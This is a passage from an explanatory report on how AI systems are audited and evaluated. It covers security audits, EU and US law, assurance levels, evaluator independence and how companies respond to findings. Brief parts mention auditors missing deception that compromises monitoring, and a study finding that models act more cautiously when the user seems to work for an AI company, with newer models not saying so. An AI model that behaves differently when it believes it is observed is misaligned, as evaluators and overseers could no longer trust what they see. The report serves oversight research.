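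Some of the advice applies directly to AI. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends preventing automatic defences from interfering with the test, to learn how well the system would hold up if those defences failed. AISI switched off Astra's classifiers for much the same reason. The Council also warns that a weakness in one place may come from poor practices that have caused the same weakness elsewhere, so the owner should look beyond the reported case when making repairs.

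A penetration test doesn't produce a violation rate or a complete count of weaknesses. In one of the guidance's case studies, a retailer and its testers agreed that testing could stop once the testers extracted data or took control of a server.

Whether a report is clean also depends on the standard used. The same retailer had no intrusion prevention at its backup site and was open to an attack that could take its website down. Both were serious problems for a shop, but it could get a clean report without fixing either because the card-security requirement didn't cover them. In a guide for the US standards institute NIST, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) list finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance with a policy as separate uses of security testing. A buyer should find out which of the two a report was for.

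### A pass rate beside these reports

A security officer who is used to these documents would find "99.4% pass" very thin:

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | Penetration test | Vendor's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Outside auditor | Testers independent of the system's managers | Usually the vendor |
| Subject | The supplier's controls over a period | Resistance to attack during the test | The system's results on a test suite |
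| Failures | Each exception, often with management's reply | Each finding, with severity and retest | A percentage |
| Behaviour of the AI | Seldom covered | Covered only if in scope | Covered, but with all rules combined |

The pass rate is still the only one of the three that normally gives any information about the AI's behaviour. A vendor could present pass rates in the layout of a SOC 2 report, with a row for each safety rule showing the configuration, the number of applicable cases, the violations and the vendor's response.

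AI-specific standards mostly add information about how an evaluation took place. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template with six kinds of context: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process and the review arrangements. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions". NPR reports that it includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest.

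STREAM is narrower, covering reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so all three companies could have disclosed more by adopting one another's best practices.

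ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is closer to SOC 2. Certification covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a buyer can't use it to learn how often a particular agent breaks a particular rule.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires test logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get credit. A support agent for a phone company probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the testing procedures, test data and metrics, and to include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

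A provider therefore can't satisfy the Act with a percentage alone. The signature makes a named person answerable for the report, but it doesn't show that the log is complete or that nobody altered it beforehand. The Act sets no maximum violation rate, so the regulator has to judge whether the results are good enough for the system's purpose. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to what the documentation should contain and how providers should keep it.

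Other articles cover the records that a system produces in use:

| Provision | Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV and Article 18 | Technical documentation, including test logs | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Events the system records automatically in use | Provider, if it controls the logs | 6 months |
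| Article 26 | The same events | The organisation using the system, if it controls the logs | 6 months |

Because the retention periods differ, a regulator investigating a complaint about a year-old decision may be able to read how the system behaved in tests but not what it did in that case. Other laws may require longer retention, and a buyer can write a longer period into the contract.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

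Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate obligations, and can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the evaluations behind that judgement. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which may be complete agent runs. The AI Office can ask for more.

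Five samples help check whether the test was realistic and whether the judge's verdicts make sense, but they are far too few to check a rate. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs, five random runs have a 59% chance of containing no violation. Even if all five are clean, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 45%. An official who doubts a reported rate should therefore use the power to request more samples, drawn at random from the applicable cases. Buyers have less evidence, because the full report goes to the AI Office and not to them.

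### What American laws and pledges require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detailed evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under the approach behind the law, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies gain powers to verify their claims.

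The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require them to publish test logs or violation counts, or to hire an auditor. It bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban doesn't cover a vendor's claims about refunds or phone lines.

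Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Whether it does will depend on choices California makes now, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The Carnegie report also calls on the state to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

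According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but developers can report only the incidents they notice.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. Those audits will help buyers more if the auditors rerun some of the tests. Rerunning tests can catch a misleading pass rate, which an auditor would probably miss by only confirming that the developer followed its published procedures.

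California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern outside verifiers and auditors. The state defines a covered AI audit in terms of the controls needed to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's summary of California's new auditor framework. Such an audit resembles a SOC 2 examination. A company could pass it even if its agent broke one of the company's own rules in a quarter of applicable cases, as long as state law doesn't require controls against that failure.

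On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord leaves open how much evidence the auditor or evaluator will see.

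### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe a few weeks of testing through a public interface or years of access to everything a company does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
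| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs, with authority to examine anything | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing; hardware; sites, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

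The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for pass rates. At level 1, auditors run their own tests but largely take the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations, which can reveal whether it picked the favourable results. They also compare statistical patterns in the model's output to check that they are testing the same model that customers use.

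Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. When the paper came out in January 2026, level 3 was at best very difficult and level 4 was not feasible, partly because the technology for verifying how a company uses its computers was not ready.

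The levels apply to a whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still be misleading. The auditors may examine a flagship product while a riskier model runs internally, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company may also change the configuration after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to expire when those conditions change.

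The scale is a good guide to how much an auditor could have discovered. It is less informative about the quality of the work, because an auditor with months of access can still use unrealistic tests or a poor judge. Several contributors to the proposal also stand to benefit from it, because they work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems. A high level for the developer wouldn't settle the mobile operator's question, because the developer's auditor has probably never seen the operator's configuration.

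### Time, access and independence in practice

Some current evaluations fall short of the first level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate Astra before release. According to NPR, it reduced the scope and ended up with four. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

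Four days of testing without an alarming result would be weak evidence of safety. We know the evaluation lasted four days only because SecureBio disclosed it, which is a strong argument for standards like AEF-1.

Developers and outside experts also disagree about what evaluators are for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for such claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics and criteria. An evaluator who can only check the developer's claims may never look at a rule the developer left out.

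Independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. NPR reports that METR, which has evaluated models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels the evaluations METR carried out in partnership with a developer, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

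Policy researchers have similar ties. One Carnegie report writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These ties don't show that their work is biased, and people with the necessary expertise will often have worked with the companies. But readers need to know about the ties to take them into account.

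Embedded evaluators are the newest attempt to solve the problem of access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in the same arrangement.

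In the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko sets out Amodei's terms for evaluators. They would have about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams and would be free to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

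The critics Krywko interviewed doubt this would work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators who share an office and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Accenture has a further conflict of interest, because another part of its business works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies.

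Embedded evaluators should have much more time than SecureBio had, and they can talk to the people who built the system. Chiodo considers that essential, since a million documents are useless to an auditor who can't ask anyone about them. The extra time and access make problems easier to find, but being embedded may make them harder to report. An outside body that reviewed the redactions and could overrule them would partly solve this.

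An evaluator who works inside the company may also see slightly better behaviour than a customer would, if the model recognises them as a member of staff. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

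### What companies do with the findings

The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

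The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings (86%). They counted a response only if the company described a particular step, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The 154 would therefore include any problem that a company fixed without saying so publicly. The study is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted, but it doesn't show how often companies did nothing.

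Governments didn't do much with the findings either. The Belfer Center study documents an effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse results, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

ANS Group's explanation for its unsigned handbooks was weak, but its customers could at least read it alongside the failure. A penetration tester normally returns to check whether a repair worked. The Belfer Center study recommends formal arrangements of this kind for AI, based on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. In the meantime, a large buyer can require by contract that the vendor answer every significant outside finding in writing, say which configuration contains the repair, and let the evaluator test it again.
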